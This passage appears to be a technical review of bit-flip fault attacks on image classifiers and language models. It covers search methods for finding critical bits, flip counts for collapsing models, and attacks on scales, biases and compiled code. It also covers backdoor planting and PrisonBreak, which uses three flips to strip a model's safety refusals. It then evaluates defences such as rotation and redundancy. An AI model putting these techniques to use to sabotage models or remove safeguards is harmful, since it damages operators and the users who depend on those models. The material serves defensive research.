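with a minus sign for the top bit. The top bit of a weight therefore counts 128 times as much as the lowest. A bit that is now 0 is worth flipping if its gradient is positive, and a bit that is now 1 if its gradient is negative. The attack then goes round a loop:

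1. In each layer, flip the bit with the largest gradient, record the error on the batch of images, and restore the bit.
2. Compare the layers, and flip for good the bit that raised the error most.
3. Recompute the gradients in the damaged network and start again, until accuracy falls to the level of guessing.

The search needs trial flips because a gradient predicts only the effect of a small change, and flipping a weight's top bit moves the weight by half its range. The search picks the best next bit at each step without looking ahead, so it can miss a smaller set of bits that cause damage only when flipped together.

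The best-known result concerns ResNet-18, a classifier that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. It gets 69.8% right at full precision and 69.5% with 8-bit weights. After the attacker flipped 13 of its 93 million bits, the 8-bit version was right about 0.1% of the time, no better than guessing. A hundred random flips lowered its accuracy by less than one percentage point. AlexNet, an older classifier, took 17 flips, and two larger networks in the same family as ResNet-18 took 11 each. These are medians of five runs, and the number of flips varies a good deal between runs, depending on the images the attacker happens to draw. On a small 8-bit network called ResNet-44, the five runs needed 6, 10, 11, 13 and 22 flips.

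Rakin and colleagues also tried training a network to withstand the attack by including a version of it with one bit flipped at each training step, but this didn't help. They attributed the failure to the size of the search space, since a network that has learned to tolerate several particular flips still has tens of millions of other bits to attack.

The location of the flips also matters. Twenty flips in the first layer of VGG16, another image classifier, reduced its accuracy to that of random guessing among ten classes, while twenty in its last layer left it at about 85% accuracy. An error in an early layer passes through all the later ones and can grow along the way.

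### Attacks that need only the weights

Some later attacks used synthetic images instead of real test images, and others aimed to produce chosen wrong answers or plant hidden triggers. Deep Neural Lesion, an attack by Galil and colleagues, needs no images, gradients or search. The attacker reads the weights and flips the sign bits of the largest ones in the first ten layers.

The reasoning behind it comes from pruning, the practice of deleting unimportant weights. When training ends, the error is near a minimum, so its gradient is close to zero and the effect of a change depends on the curvature H, which measures how sharply the error rises on either side. Moving a weight by Δw raises the error by about ½H(Δw)². In a floating-point weight, flipping the sign bit turns w into −w, a change of −2w, so the error rises by about

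½H(2w)² = 2Hw².

If the curvature is similar across a layer, the largest weights are the best targets, and the attacker can find them by sorting the weights by magnitude. This reasoning relies on an approximation for small changes, but flipping the sign of a large weight is a large change, so the evidence for it is mostly experimental.

In image models, which slide small grids of weights called kernels across the picture, the attack also flips at most one weight per kernel. Flipping the signs of two weights, w₁ and w₂, in the same kernel changes its output by −2(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂), where x₁ and x₂ are the pixel values they multiply, and the two terms can partly cancel.

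Two sign flips destroyed 99.8% of the accuracy of ResNet-50, a larger relative of ResNet-18. With ten flips each, 43 of 48 image classifiers lost more than 60% of their accuracy. Random sign flips did much less damage. In many of the networks, even 100,000 of them did not consistently lower accuracy.

The damage can depend heavily on which layers the attacker chooses. In ShuffleNetV2, a compact classifier, the largest weights are near the end. Flipping the five largest in the whole network reduced its accuracy by 0.39%, while flipping the five largest in the first ten layers reduced it by 99.8%.

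Galil and colleagues then attacked three language models on a fixed set of 50 mathematics problems. Two sign flips cut the accuracy of Qwen3-30B-A3B, a model with 30 billion weights, from 78% to zero, whereas it still got 70% after 27 random sign flips. The result is surprising because this is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token (a word or piece of a word) through only a few of its many sub-networks, or experts. Damage to one expert can also spoil tokens that don't pass through it, because each token's internal signals feed into the tokens that come after it. In a related test with one exponent flip, the prompt passed through the damaged expert, and the text was gibberish from the start even though its first several words did not pass through that expert.

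The two smaller models took more flips to collapse, and their results weaken the claim that the attack needs no access to a running model. Qwen3-4B collapsed after 14 flips when the attacker could choose from all layers, but 30 flips in the first five blocks of layers reduced its accuracy by only 2.3%. For the other two models, targeting the early blocks worked better. The lowest flip counts come from picking the better rule after seeing the results of both. An attacker with full visibility could do this, but one who could not run the model would not know which rule to use.

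Flipping exponent bits takes less care. One well-chosen flip of a top exponent bit in the first five blocks reduced all three language models to 0%.

ONEFLIP (2025), the one-flip backdoor attack that Liu and Chen cite, assumes a floating-point image classifier whose weights the attacker can read. The attacker picks a weight in the final layer that links one internal signal to the class they want, and flips an exponent bit that makes the weight moderately larger. For example, flipping the lowest exponent bit turns 0.75 into 1.5. Ordinary images rarely make that signal strong, so accuracy hardly changes. The attacker then computes a faint pattern that makes the signal strong, and the classifier assigns images with that pattern to the chosen class.

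### Language models

The idea that a language model might depend on a single weight first came from research on compression. In 2025 Yu and colleagues described "super weights", single weights whose removal raises perplexity by orders of magnitude. They found these weights by following activation outliers (internal signals far larger than those around them) back to their source. Researchers have since traced single-bit failures of a small language model, OPT-125M, to such outliers.

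Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, repeated the experiment on five models with known super weights, setting those weights to zero. Perplexity rose by orders of magnitude in all five. In OLMo-7B, which has 7 billion weights, it rose from 9.59 to 42,024. They also ran 1,000 random passages through the smaller OLMo-1B, and the same nine weights produced the largest signals every time. The weak points therefore depend on the model rather than the input, so an attacker can find them in advance.

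Subramanian and colleagues zeroed the largest weights in five further models and found no measurable effect. In language models, a weight's size alone does not reliably predict its importance, which fits the uneven results of Deep Neural Lesion.

These experiments zero weights instead of flipping bits, and zeroing an 8-bit integer weight can take several flips. But an attacker has no reason to aim for zero. Flipping the sign bit of a floating-point weight changes it twice as much as zeroing it does, so the experiments may understate what one flip can do.

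AttentionBreaker was an early attack that collapsed a large language model with a few bit flips. It ranks weights by a combination of size and gradient, then reduces the number of bits to flip with an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly varies and recombines promising sets of bits. *SilentStriker* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) reports that three flips lowered the 8-billion-weight Llama 3's score on the MMLU exam from 67% to 0% and raised its perplexity from 12.6 to about 470,000. Guessing would earn 25%, so a score of 0% means that the model no longer produces recognizable answers.

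Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan (2025), in *SBFA*, reduced the number of flips needed to one, while keeping the changed weight within the range of values already in its layer. A check for abnormally large weights would therefore miss the change. They score each weight by multiplying its gradient by the largest change that one flip can make within that range. In a layer whose weights run from −1 to 1, a weight of 0.5 can become −0.5 through its sign bit, but not 32,768 through its top exponent bit. The search then tests the 100 highest-scoring flips. It skips scoring weights that cannot make this list, so it computed only 15,569 scores for a model of 14.8 billion weights.

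The experiments covered seven models with 1.7 to 14 billion weights, tested on MMLU and on judging whether film reviews are positive. With weights in BF16, a 16-bit floating-point format with as many exponent bits as the 32-bit one, a single flip made every model score worse than guessing on both tests. In the 8-bit versions, an attacker who could change only the 8-bit weights needed one flip in 11 of 14 cases, and 3, 5 and 7 flips in the other three. An attacker who could also change the few values that stay in floating point never needed more than one flip.

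In each BF16 model, the search found between 8 and 53 bits that could individually cause this failure on MMLU. The true numbers may be higher, because the search tries only its highest-scoring candidates. A defender who finds and protects one of these bits has therefore probably left others exposed.

Attacks with other goals take different numbers of flips. Xu and colleagues designed SilentStriker to make a model answer wrongly in fluent text, so that users would not notice anything broken. It lowers the probability of the key words in the model's original answers, leaving out words such as prepositions and conjunctions, while it holds perplexity down. The usual method of raising the error on the next word can't do this, because perplexity is the exponential of that error and rises with it. Fifty flips in an 8-bit Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights cut its score on school mathematics problems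 from 65.7% to 7.6%. A second language model rated how natural the text sounded at 61.1 out of 100, down from 66.0, and gave AttentionBreaker's text zero.

Xu and colleagues chose 50 flips in advance, but accuracy had already fallen steeply after 20, so 50 isn't the minimum. They also describe PrisonBreak, an attack on a model's safety training. Three flips made a 7-billion-weight Llama 2 refuse 86% less often, and the model kept 98% of its accuracy on ordinary tasks. *BitHydra* (2025) describes an attack that makes models produce overly long text, which raises the operator's costs. After one to four flips, more than 90% of prompts produced text up to the length limit of 2,048 tokens.

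The most dramatic claim, and the hardest to interpret, comes from Yan, Lu and colleagues (2025). In *Has the Two-Decade-Old Prophecy Come True?*, they studied quantized Qwen and DeepSeek models in GGUF, a popular single-file format. They report that flipping one bit cut accuracy from 73.5% to 0%, and that other single-bit flips made models reason badly, state falsehoods or produce harmful text. They compared 15 bits chosen by their search with 15 random ones.

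They describe each group, however, as undergoing "500-bit flip units", and the models with random flips averaged only 57.3% accuracy. If these models also started near 73.5%, the random flips lowered their accuracy by about 16 points. A single random flip in a quantized model normally does far less damage, so the trials may have involved many flips each. The results of Guo and colleagues make a one-bit collapse entirely believable and are much better evidence for it than these trials.

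### Why counts for the same model differ

Several of these attacks went after versions of the same 8-billion-weight model family:

| Attack | Reported by | Model and writable bits | Flips | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SBFA | Guo and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, 8-bit weights | 1 | MMLU from 69% to 0% |
| AttentionBreaker | Xu and colleagues | Llama 3 8B, 8-bit weights | 3 | MMLU from 67% to 0% |
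| Deep Neural Lesion | Galil and colleagues | Llama 3.1 Nemotron Nano 8B, sign bits in the first five blocks | 32 | mathematics from 94% to 0% |
| SilentStriker | Xu and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, 8-bit weights | 50 | mathematics from 65.7% to 7.6%, text still fluent |

SilentStriker needs more flips because its goal of keeping the text fluent rules out the most destructive ones. Deep Neural Lesion needs more flips than SBFA mainly because it uses less information. When Galil and colleagues used one forward and one backward pass on random input, the number of flips fell from 32 to 17. SBFA and AttentionBreaker have the same goal and target the same kind of weights, so the difference in their flip counts probably reflects a better search, along with small differences between the two models.

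Even repeating the same attack can give a different flip count. Rakin and colleagues needed 11 flips to take an 8-bit ResNet-50 below 0.2% accuracy. When Galil and colleagues reran the attack, progressive bit search, on an 8-bit ResNet-50, they needed five flips to remove 99.7% of its accuracy, which also leaves about 0.2%. They don't explain the difference. The two teams may have started from different trained versions of the network, or Galil's team may have happened to draw images on which the attack works better, and the original runs varied enough that such a gap is unremarkable. On the same model, Deep Neural Lesion took eight flips, and its one-pass version removed 99.4% of the accuracy with one. DeepHammer, which flips only bits that can be flipped in a real memory chip, used 23 and removed only 75.4%.

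Differences in reporting add to the variation. Rakin and colleagues give the median of five runs, and Guo and colleagues give the best of three. The best run is the relevant one for an attacker who can repeat the search offline, because only that run's bits have to flip on the victim's machine. The tests are also often small, with 100 questions for SBFA and 50 for Deep Neural Lesion. Tests of this size can establish a collapse, since no correct answers out of 50 implies, with 95% confidence, a true accuracy below about 6%, but they are too small to measure a modest loss.

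The flip cost is the smallest number of flips that works, so the lowest count found for a given goal and writable domain is the best estimate. Higher counts mostly reflect weaker searches. Going by the lowest counts, collapsing an unprotected network takes one flip for many current language models and between one and about twenty for most quantized image classifiers in these studies.

### Size does not work as redundancy

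Large networks seem to have far more weights than they need, but most of the evidence suggests that the surplus does not protect them as spare copies would. When Hong and colleagues doubled the width of the layers in a digit-recognition network, the share of vulnerable weights stayed at 50%, so the number of single points of failure grew with the network. ResNet-34 stores nearly twice as many bits as ResNet-18 but took fewer flips to break, 11 rather than 13. Galil and colleagues compared small and large members of five families of image classifiers and found no clear link between size and resistance. In the BF16 tests of Guo and colleagues, one flip was enough to break both the 1.7-billion-weight and the 14-billion-weight versions of Qwen3.

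Yan and colleagues found the opposite, but with many more flips. After 5,000 flips, a model with 1.5 billion weights was right 4.8% of the time and a model with 70 billion was right 58.4% of the time. Both findings can be true, because a fixed number of scattered errors damages a smaller fraction of a larger model's weights, but the larger model still has a few weights on which everything depends. The duplicated neurons of El Mhamdi and Guerraoui protect a network because each copy does the same job and carries only a share of the original weight. Ordinary training doesn't guarantee that the extra weights in a larger model work this way.

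### How much full visibility buys

How much an attacker gains from reading the weights depends on which bits they can change. In 32-bit floating-point models, the gain is small. Hong and colleagues estimate that flipping the top exponent bit of one of VGG16's weights, without knowing anything about the weights, cuts the model's accuracy by more than a tenth 42% of the time. An attacker who can read the weights succeeds every time, but one who can't needs only two or three attempts on average. Galil and colleagues found that a single random exponent flip could reduce Qwen3-30B-A3B's accuracy from 78% to 6%.

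Seeing the whole system helps an attacker far more when the attacker can change only sign bits or 8-bit weights. Two chosen sign flips ruin ResNet-50, while many similar networks still work after tens of thousands of random sign flips. Access to gradients and test data helps much less once the attacker can read the weights. On the 8-bit ResNet-50, Deep Neural Lesion needed eight flips without gradients or test data, and progressive bit search needed five with both.

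CoarseHammer, an attack by Abumandour and colleagues, does not need to know the weight values. On four small networks for images and sound, its median successful run took 2 to 4 bit flips to reduce accuracy to the level of guessing, compared with 6 to 19 for progressive bit search, which has full visibility. This seems at first to show that full visibility is worthless to an attacker.

The two attacks changed different bits, however. Progressive bit search flipped only bits in the 8-bit weights, while CoarseHammer targeted the small parts of a quantized model that stay in high precision, such as the biases, constants that a layer adds to its sums. In these networks each bias is a 32-bit integer. Flipping bit k changes it by 2^k steps whatever its value. For the upper bits that is millions or billions of steps, so the attacker doesn't need to know the value. One random flip in the high-precision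 parts of ResNet18 lowered its accuracy by a median of 75 percentage points.

A fairer comparison lets both attackers change the same kinds of values. Guo and colleagues come close to this in tests where a white-box search could change the high-precision values as well as the 8-bit weights. One flip was enough for every language model they tried. CoarseHammer's median successful run needed up to 24 flips on the language models that Abumandour and colleagues tested, and on the hardest of them nearly a fifth of runs had not succeeded after 64. The models were different, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that reading the weights can reduce the number of flips an attacker needs by a factor of ten or more and make success much more certain.

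CoarseHammer is effective mostly because the attacker knows where the high-precision parts are. When Abumandour and colleagues scattered 64 flips at random over all the bits of the same language models, at most 12.5% of runs reduced a model's performance to the level of guessing. Keeping the weights secret therefore gives an operator only modest protection if the architecture is public and those parts are left writable.

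An attacker's knowledge of the weights can also go out of date, because some operators keep training a model after deployment. This can invalidate a list of target bits that the attacker computed earlier. Abumandour and colleagues simulated this with six networks, flipping up to four bits in each of 50 rounds of further training. CoarseHammer still reduced four of the networks to guessing in every run, because training changes neither the size nor the number format of its targets. The other two networks recovered part of their accuracy between flips and collapsed in 92% and 44% of runs.

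Further training offers less protection when the network started from a public one. Engineers often freeze the early layers of a public network and train only the last part for their own task. In the two cases Hong and colleagues examined, every vulnerable weight they found in the frozen layers of the public network was also vulnerable in the private network built from it. An attacker who has never seen the private network can find those weights by downloading the public one.

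## Single flips outside the weight matrices

Most attacks and defences concern the weight matrices, the large tables that hold nearly all of a model's numbers. Memory also holds smaller parts of the model and the program that runs it, and a single bit flip in some of these can do as much damage as changing thousands of weights. A quantized model has scales and biases. A language model has normalization values, which adjust the strength of the signals between layers, and an embedding table, which holds a list of numbers for every token the model can read.

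### How one value governs thousands of weights

In a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the weight matrix has a row of 4,096 weights for each output. Many quantized models keep one scale per row, so an error in a scale affects all 4,096 weights in its row. A normalization value multiplies one of the layer's inputs, which is then multiplied by one weight in every row. Making a normalization value ten times larger therefore has the same effect as making a whole column of 4,096 weights ten times larger. A bias is added to an output, so an error in it shifts that output by the same amount whatever the model's input.

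To keep the sums small, suppose a row has only three weights, the integers 89, −40 and 25, and a scale of about 0.0039. If the incoming signals are 2, 1 and −1, the output is

0.0039 × (178 − 40 − 25) ≈ 0.44.

Flipping the top bit of the first weight turns 89 into −39 and changes the output to −0.56. The attacker could instead flip one bit of the scale, which is about 1.01 × 2^−8 in 32-bit floating point. Changing the exponent bit worth 8 from 0 to 1 raises the scale to 1.01 and the output to about 114, which is 256 times too large. This has the same effect as multiplying every weight in the row by 256, but the stored integers are still correct, so checking them would not reveal the error. The other rows have their own scales and still give the right outputs, but the error spreads when the next layer combines all the outputs.

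### Scales

Gongye and Fei (2024), in *One Flip Away from Chaos*, identified scales as single points of failure in quantized image classifiers. Each scale they studied was an 8-bit integer used for a whole layer. One flip can't enlarge such an integer as much as it can a floating-point number, but it can still make the layer's results far too large. The hardware adds up products of 8-bit numbers in a 32-bit total, then divides the total by the scale so that the result fits into 8 bits. In their example, flipping the top bit of a scale changes it from 134 to 6. This makes the results about 22 times too large, and the hardware clips most of them to the minimum or maximum 8-bit value. A digit-reading network was reduced to guessing as a result.

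They then flipped the top bit of each layer's scale, one at a time, in two classifiers that sort photographs into 1,000 classes. More than half of the flips in ResNet-18 and 35% of those in the larger ResNet-50 reduced the classifier to guessing. Progressive bit search, which flips bits in the weights, needed 13 flips to do the same to ResNet-18. Layers near the input were the most sensitive. Layers with a shortcut around them were less sensitive, because part of the signal bypasses the damage.

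An attacker can also plant a backdoor by flipping bits in the scales. *Your Scale Factors are My Weapon* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this on vision transformers, which are image classifiers built much like language models. With 50 flips, the attack sent more than 90% of images containing the trigger to the chosen class on all five architectures tested. It needed 8 to 20 times fewer flips than the best earlier attack. It still needed far more than one, presumably because changing a scale disturbs a whole group of weights and a backdoor has to leave ordinary images alone.

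### Biases, normalization values and embeddings

Abumandour and colleagues compared biases with weights in six small image and audio networks. They flipped one random bit in a table of biases or weights, measured the squared change in the network's final scores, and averaged over 200 trials. A flip in a typical table of biases had 65 to 12,000 times the effect of a flip in a typical table of quantized weights. In ResNet18, a typical flip in the high-precision parts also spread further, changing 54% of the internal signals by more than a tenth, compared with 1% for a flip in the weights.

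In language models, the CoarseHammer attack targeted the normalization values, which usually stay in floating point. Many random flips there hit fraction bits and do little, which helps explain why the attack needed more flips on language models. An attacker who sees the whole system would target the exponent bits, which fits the one-flip collapses that Guo and colleagues found. Quantizing the weights more heavily doesn't help, because the usual formats leave the normalization values unchanged. CoarseHammer still succeeded in 96% of runs on a 3-billion-weight Llama in 6-bit and 4-bit formats.

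There is less evidence on embeddings. Each token has its own row in the embedding table, so a flip mostly affects texts that contain that token, unless the model uses the same table to choose its next word. Embeddings therefore seem better suited to a backdoor than to causing general collapse. Liu and Chen cite an attack of this kind and two proposed remedies, replacing the entries for rare tokens and randomizing the layout of the table. Randomizing the layout would hardly slow down an attacker who can see it.

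### Program code

Gongye and Fei also tested the rest of the file. They compiled a tiny digit-recognition model for a commercial accelerator chip into a 5.8-kilobyte file and flipped each of its roughly 47,000 bits in turn. After each flip, they ran the altered model on the chip with 10,000 test images, while a second computer restarted the chip whenever it froze. About 21% of the flips were fatal: 8.7% crashed the application, 8.1% froze the whole system, and 4.5% reduced accuracy by at least a fifth.

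| Part of the file | Size in bytes | Share of bits whose flip was fatal |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and biases | 568 | 0.3% |
| Configuration | 1,024 | 13% |
| Names of the file's regions | 800 | 26% |
| Code for the three layers | 1,672 | 22 to 35% |
| File footer | 764 | 39% |

Among the weights and biases, the harmful flips were in the top two bits of the last layer's biases, and the worst cut accuracy from 93% to 46%. Gongye and Fei compared many compiled models of the same structure and worked out that the compiler writes the scales into the instructions rather than storing them with the weights and biases. This accounts for some of the fatal bits in the code.

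The same network did worse in a format for ordinary processors. In that format, 41% of flips were fatal, though nearly all of these caused crashes, and only 0.1% of flips severely reduced accuracy. Neither percentage would apply to a large model, where weights fill almost the entire file. Some of the fatal bits may also matter less if an attacker flips them after the file is loaded. Gongye and Fei edited the file before loading, and a program that has already looked up a layer's name may not need it again.

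Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Compiled Models, Built-In Exploits*, looked for a more useful kind of flip, one that ruins the answers but leaves the program running. They examined 16 stand-alone programs compiled from neural networks with Amazon's TVM and Meta's Glow. The programs had an average of about 16,600 bits each, roughly 2% of the code, any one of which could do this if flipped. Quantized models had a smaller share of such bits but much longer programs, so each still had more than 10,000.

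These flips turn one valid instruction into another. In one case, a comparison that should stop only surplus threads (parallel strands of the calculation) read the wrong value, so every thread stopped without computing anything. In another, an instruction stored its results two bytes away from the right place. The computer later read halves of two neighbouring numbers as a single number, so 0.69 became about 169 million.

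The attacker in this study knows the network's structure but not its weights. The attacker trains ten networks with that structure on random noise with random labels, compiles each into a program, and looks for bits that are fatal when flipped in all ten. Only the first program needs a full search, because in each later one the attacker tests only the bits that were fatal in all the earlier ones. The search took 41 hours per program on average. The networks must be trained, even if only on noise, because networks with untrained weights tend to fail at different bits.

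Many fatal bits carry over between models. When Chen and colleagues trained the same structure on three different sets of images, usually about half of one model's fatal bits were also fatal in the other two, although for a quantized GoogLeNet only about a sixth were. About 70% of the bits that passed the test on all ten noise-trained networks were fatal in the victim, compared with 2% of bits picked at random.

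In 45 attacks on real memory, the first flip succeeded 71% of the time, and the attacks took 1.4 flips on average. They took more than one because the attacker didn't know the weights. Each flip either works alone or fails, so an attacker who sees the whole system could test flips on the victim's exact program beforehand and would need only one.

### The cheapest part sets the cost

An attack that changes only the biases is still an attack on the whole model. If the attacker can write anywhere, the number of flips needed to break the model is at most the number needed in its most vulnerable part, and may be lower if combining flips across parts does more damage. Suppose an attacker can cause a collapse with ten flips in the weights or two in the scales. A defence that requires 100 times as many flips in the weights raises the first number to 1,000, but the attacker can still cause a collapse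 with two flips in the scales. The defence therefore gives a 100-fold increase when only the weights are writable, but no increase when everything is.

A defence called Aegis adds small classifiers after many of a network's layers and picks one at random to answer each input, so that damage to a late layer affects only some of the answers. Aegis multiplies the number of flips that progressive bit search needs by up to 38, but when Abumandour and colleagues attacked the biases of a protected ResNet18, the median number of flips rose only from four to six. Most of the biases they hit were in the earliest layers, which feed at least eight of the nine classifiers, so the classifiers failed together. Training the added classifiers to withstand this attack raised the median to ten.

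Some defences deliberately leave out biases or normalization values. Abumandour and colleagues mention an error-correcting code that skips the 32-bit biases, and a repair method that assumes biases and normalization values are too small for Rowhammer to hit precisely. Liu and Chen's defence mixes a layer's signals together so that none of them dominates. It excludes normalization values because multiplying each signal by its own factor before mixing gives a different result from doing so after mixing. In many models, a designer could avoid this problem by multiplying the normalization values into the next layer's weights in advance, which removes them as separate targets.

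### Would copying the small parts be enough?

Protecting the small parts of a model takes little storage. In the four language models that Abumandour and colleagues attacked, the parameters outside the quantized weight tables make up less than 0.04% of the total stored. An operator could keep 99 copies of them in less than 4% of the model's size. With a majority vote among the copies, an attacker would have to flip 50 bits to change one.

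Protecting the scales can take more memory. The 8-bit format of those models stores a 16-bit scale for every 32 weights inside the weight tables, and the scales take up about 6% of that space. Three copies of them would add 12% to the model, and 99 copies would make it nearly seven times as large. SANAI's lighter code would add only about 2% and force the attacker to flip five bits. Another option is to keep the small parts in memory on the processor chip, where Rowhammer can't reach them, though researchers have caused faults there with lasers.

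This reply is probably right about scales, biases and normalization values, but the studies that exposed the problem did not test it. Gongye and Fei recommend threefold redundancy for critical uses or, failing that, a code on every four bytes of the model, but they tested neither. Abumandour and colleagues tested Aegis and a defence that limits the range of internal signals, which made no difference to their attack's success rate, but they did not test copies or codes for the small parts.

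Program code is harder to protect, even though it is small enough to copy many times. Something has to compare the copies, and if software does this, the attacker can flip bits in its instructions too. *BITSHIELD* (Chen, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which one flip makes a function return before its checksum test runs.

Their own defence makes the test hard to skip. While the model runs, the program computes a checksum of its own code and uses it as a key to decode numbers needed for a second test, which checks whether the model reached its answer in a normal way. If an attacker has altered the code, the key is wrong and the second test is likely to fail. The defence caught 97.5% of attempts by attackers who knew the defence and could target both code and weights, and it slowed the program by about 2.5%.

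BitShield detects flips without repairing them, so an attacker who only wants to stop the service may still need just one. The 2.5% of attempts that it missed also matter more than they would with accidental errors, because an attacker with a copy of the protected program could look for flips that escape detection before touching the victim's machine. If any of those flips does enough damage, the attacker still needs only one to cause wrong answers.

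## Spreading a model's influence over many weights

Another way to increase the number of bits an attacker must flip is to change the network so that no single bit matters much. The right change for a language model depends on why a few of its bits matter so much, and an experiment with random errors reveals much of the reason.

Liu and Chen flipped each bit in the linear layers of an 8-bit version of OPT-125M with a probability of 3 in 10,000, or roughly 200,000 of about 680 million bits per trial. In most of the 500 trials, perplexity stayed close to its normal value of about 25, but it passed 100 in 26 trials and reached 6,442 in the worst one.

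All the trials had nearly the same number of flips, so that number can't explain why a few failed. In some of the failed trials, Liu and Chen narrowed down the flips until they found single bits that could wreck the model on their own. They saw failures in 5.2% of trials, which is the rate expected if the model has roughly 180 such bits. The true number may be lower, since some failures may have needed several flips together.

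### Activation outliers as amplifiers

The flips traced in OPT-125M all hit weights that multiply input channel 706. A channel is one position in the list of numbers that a layer receives for each token. The values in nearby channels mostly lie between −0.2 and 0.2, but channel 706 reaches about 6, which makes it an activation outlier.

Changing a weight by Δw causes an error of x·Δw in the layer's output, where x is the signal the weight multiplies. Flipping the top bit changes any weight that feeds a given output by the same amount, so the size of the error depends only on the signal. A flip in channel 706 therefore causes an error at least 30 times as large as the same flip in an ordinary channel beside it.

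Liu and Chen also verified one single-bit failure in Llama-2-7B and one in Qwen2.5-7B. Each failure was in the channel with the strongest peak signal in its layer, out of 4,096 channels in the Llama model and 3,584 in the Qwen model. Subramanian and colleagues likewise link super weights to the outliers of each model family.

A handful of traced failures can't show that outliers cause most failures. Guo and colleagues found critical bits in many layers and in several types of parameter, so a model may well be able to collapse without an outlier being involved. Tests of a defence that targets outliers give better evidence of their role.

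### Rotating the signals

Rotated Robustness, the defence that Liu and Chen designed, spreads an outlier over many channels without changing what the layer computes. Write the incoming signals as X and the weights as W, so that the layer computes XW. Now take an orthogonal matrix Q, which is one whose transpose undoes it: QQᵀ is the identity matrix. Then

XW = X(QQᵀ)W = (XQ)(QᵀW).

The operator computes QᵀW once and stores it in place of W. While the model runs, the machine multiplies the incoming signals by Q before applying the stored weights. In exact arithmetic, the output is unchanged. Q rotates or reflects the vector of signals without changing its length.

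With four channels, a suitable Q is half of this matrix:

```
 1   1   1   1
 1  -1   1  -1
 1   1  -1  -1
 1  -1  -1   1
```

Here is what it does to one outlier, three ordinary signals and the four weights that feed one output:

| | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Channel 3 | Channel 4 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signals before | 6 | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0 | |
| Weights before | 0.1 | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0.4 | 0.70 |
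| Signals after | 3.0 | 2.8 | 3.2 | 3.0 | |
| Weights after | 0.3 | −0.4 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.70 |

Suppose a flip raises one weight by 0.5. Before the rotation, the output moves by 3.0 if the flip hits the first weight and by at most 0.1 if it hits any other. After the rotation, the output moves by 1.4 to 1.6 whichever weight the flip hits. The rotation roughly halves the largest change a flip can cause, but it increases the change caused by a flip at every other position.

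That would be a poor trade-off with four channels, but it improves as the number of channels grows. A rotation keeps the sum of the squared signals constant, so a lone signal x spread evenly over d channels becomes x/√d in each. With 4,096 channels, an outlier of 6 becomes 6/64, or about 0.09, which is smaller than many of the ordinary signals.

By the same rule, a rotation can't push the largest signal below the root mean square of all the signals, so a layer whose signals are already about equal gains nothing from rotation.

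The defence mixes channels in pairs, because multiplying by a full 4,096 × 4,096 matrix would take about as much computation as the layer itself. Each step replaces two signals a and b with (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2. One round spreads a single signal over two channels, a second round over four, and twelve rounds over 4,096. Liu and Chen run sample text through the model beforehand to rank the channels by their peak signals. To save time, the weakest channels may go through as few as five rounds, while the strongest go through every round.

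The guarantee covers each channel's contribution separately. When many channels mix, their contributions can add up in one place, and Liu and Chen don't promise that the largest signal always shrinks.

### Tests on language models

The first test repeated the random errors at the same rate on four models, with 1,000 trials per model. None of the rotated models exceeded a perplexity of 100.

| Model | Failures per 1,000 trials, unprotected | Worst perplexity, unprotected | Worst perplexity, rotated |
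|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 2 | 226 | 15.5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1 | 153 | 12.2 |
| Llama-2-7B | 1 | 934 | 6.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34 | 32,500 | 8.4 |

For the first three models, a drop from one or two failures to none is weak evidence about the failure rate. The drop in the worst perplexity and the result for Qwen2.5-7B are more convincing.

In the second test, a grey-box attacker ran progressive bit search separately on each protected model. The unprotected versions of eight models passed a perplexity of 100 after 2 to 18 flips. With rotation, OPT-125M passed that threshold at flip 79 and Qwen2.5-0.5B at flip 99. The other six were still below it when the test stopped at 100 flips, so this attack needs more than 5 times as many flips against them, and possibly far more. After 100 flips, the protected Qwen2.5-7B still scored 71.5% on questions from four MMLU subjects, close to its score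 before the attack.

A control experiment supports the explanation based on outliers. Liu and Chen kept the same amount of mixing but assigned it to channels at random, so the outliers no longer got the deepest mixing. After 100 flips, the perplexity of Llama-2-7B was 5.3 with the original assignment and about 181,000 with the random one. The original assignment did better in all 12 comparisons, across four models and three settings.

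The careful targeting matters less if every channel is fully mixed. QuaRot, an existing method that rotates language models so that they can be quantized more coarsely, gave almost the same protection on five of the eight models. It did worse on the three smallest, which lasted 40, 43 and 80 flips. Operators who rotate their models to save memory may therefore already have much of this protection.

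Forget and Rewire, an earlier defence, reroutes vulnerable connections to spread out their importance. With this defence, all eight models failed within 46 flips. Liu and Chen's implementation also made the models take 2.5 to 8.6 times as long to process a prompt, although a version built for large models might be faster.

Rotation adds comparatively little overhead. On four models, it added 0.1 to 0.6% to storage, 5 to 14% to the time to process a prompt, and 0.5 to 10% to the time to produce each new token.

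### What a white-box attacker would need

An attacker who knows Q can work out what any change to the original weights looks like after the rotation. Liu and Chen took one known single-bit failure in each of three models, computed the rotated version of the same weight change, rounded it to 8-bit integers and counted the bits that differed. All three models failed again, but the attacker had to flip thousands of bits:

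| Model | Perplexity before and after the original flip | Weights changed to rebuild it | Bits flipped to rebuild it | Aligned flips, by calculation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | 25 → 2,480 | 512 | 1,906 | 23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.1 → 428,000 | 2,048 | 6,133 | 46 |
| Llama-2-7B | 5.2 → 21,800 | 4,095 | 12,197 | 64 |

The counts are large because changing one original weight by Δw is equivalent to changing each of d rotated weights by Δw/√d, with varying signs. In a layer with 4,096 channels, a top-bit flip in one original weight is equivalent to a change of about 128/64 = 2 steps in each of the 4,096 rotated weights, if the scale stays the same. Even a small change can flip several bits. For example, going from 7 to 8 changes 00000111 to 00001000, which flips four bits. The average in Llama-2-7B was about three flips per weight.

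But the attacker has no need to rebuild the old weight change. The error in the layer's output ruined the model, and there is a cheaper way to produce it. Suppose the attacker picks k of the rotated weights that feed one output and changes each by the full Δw, choosing weights that move in the direction that makes their errors add up. Each one multiplies a signal of size x/√d, so the total error is

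k × (x/√d) × Δw.

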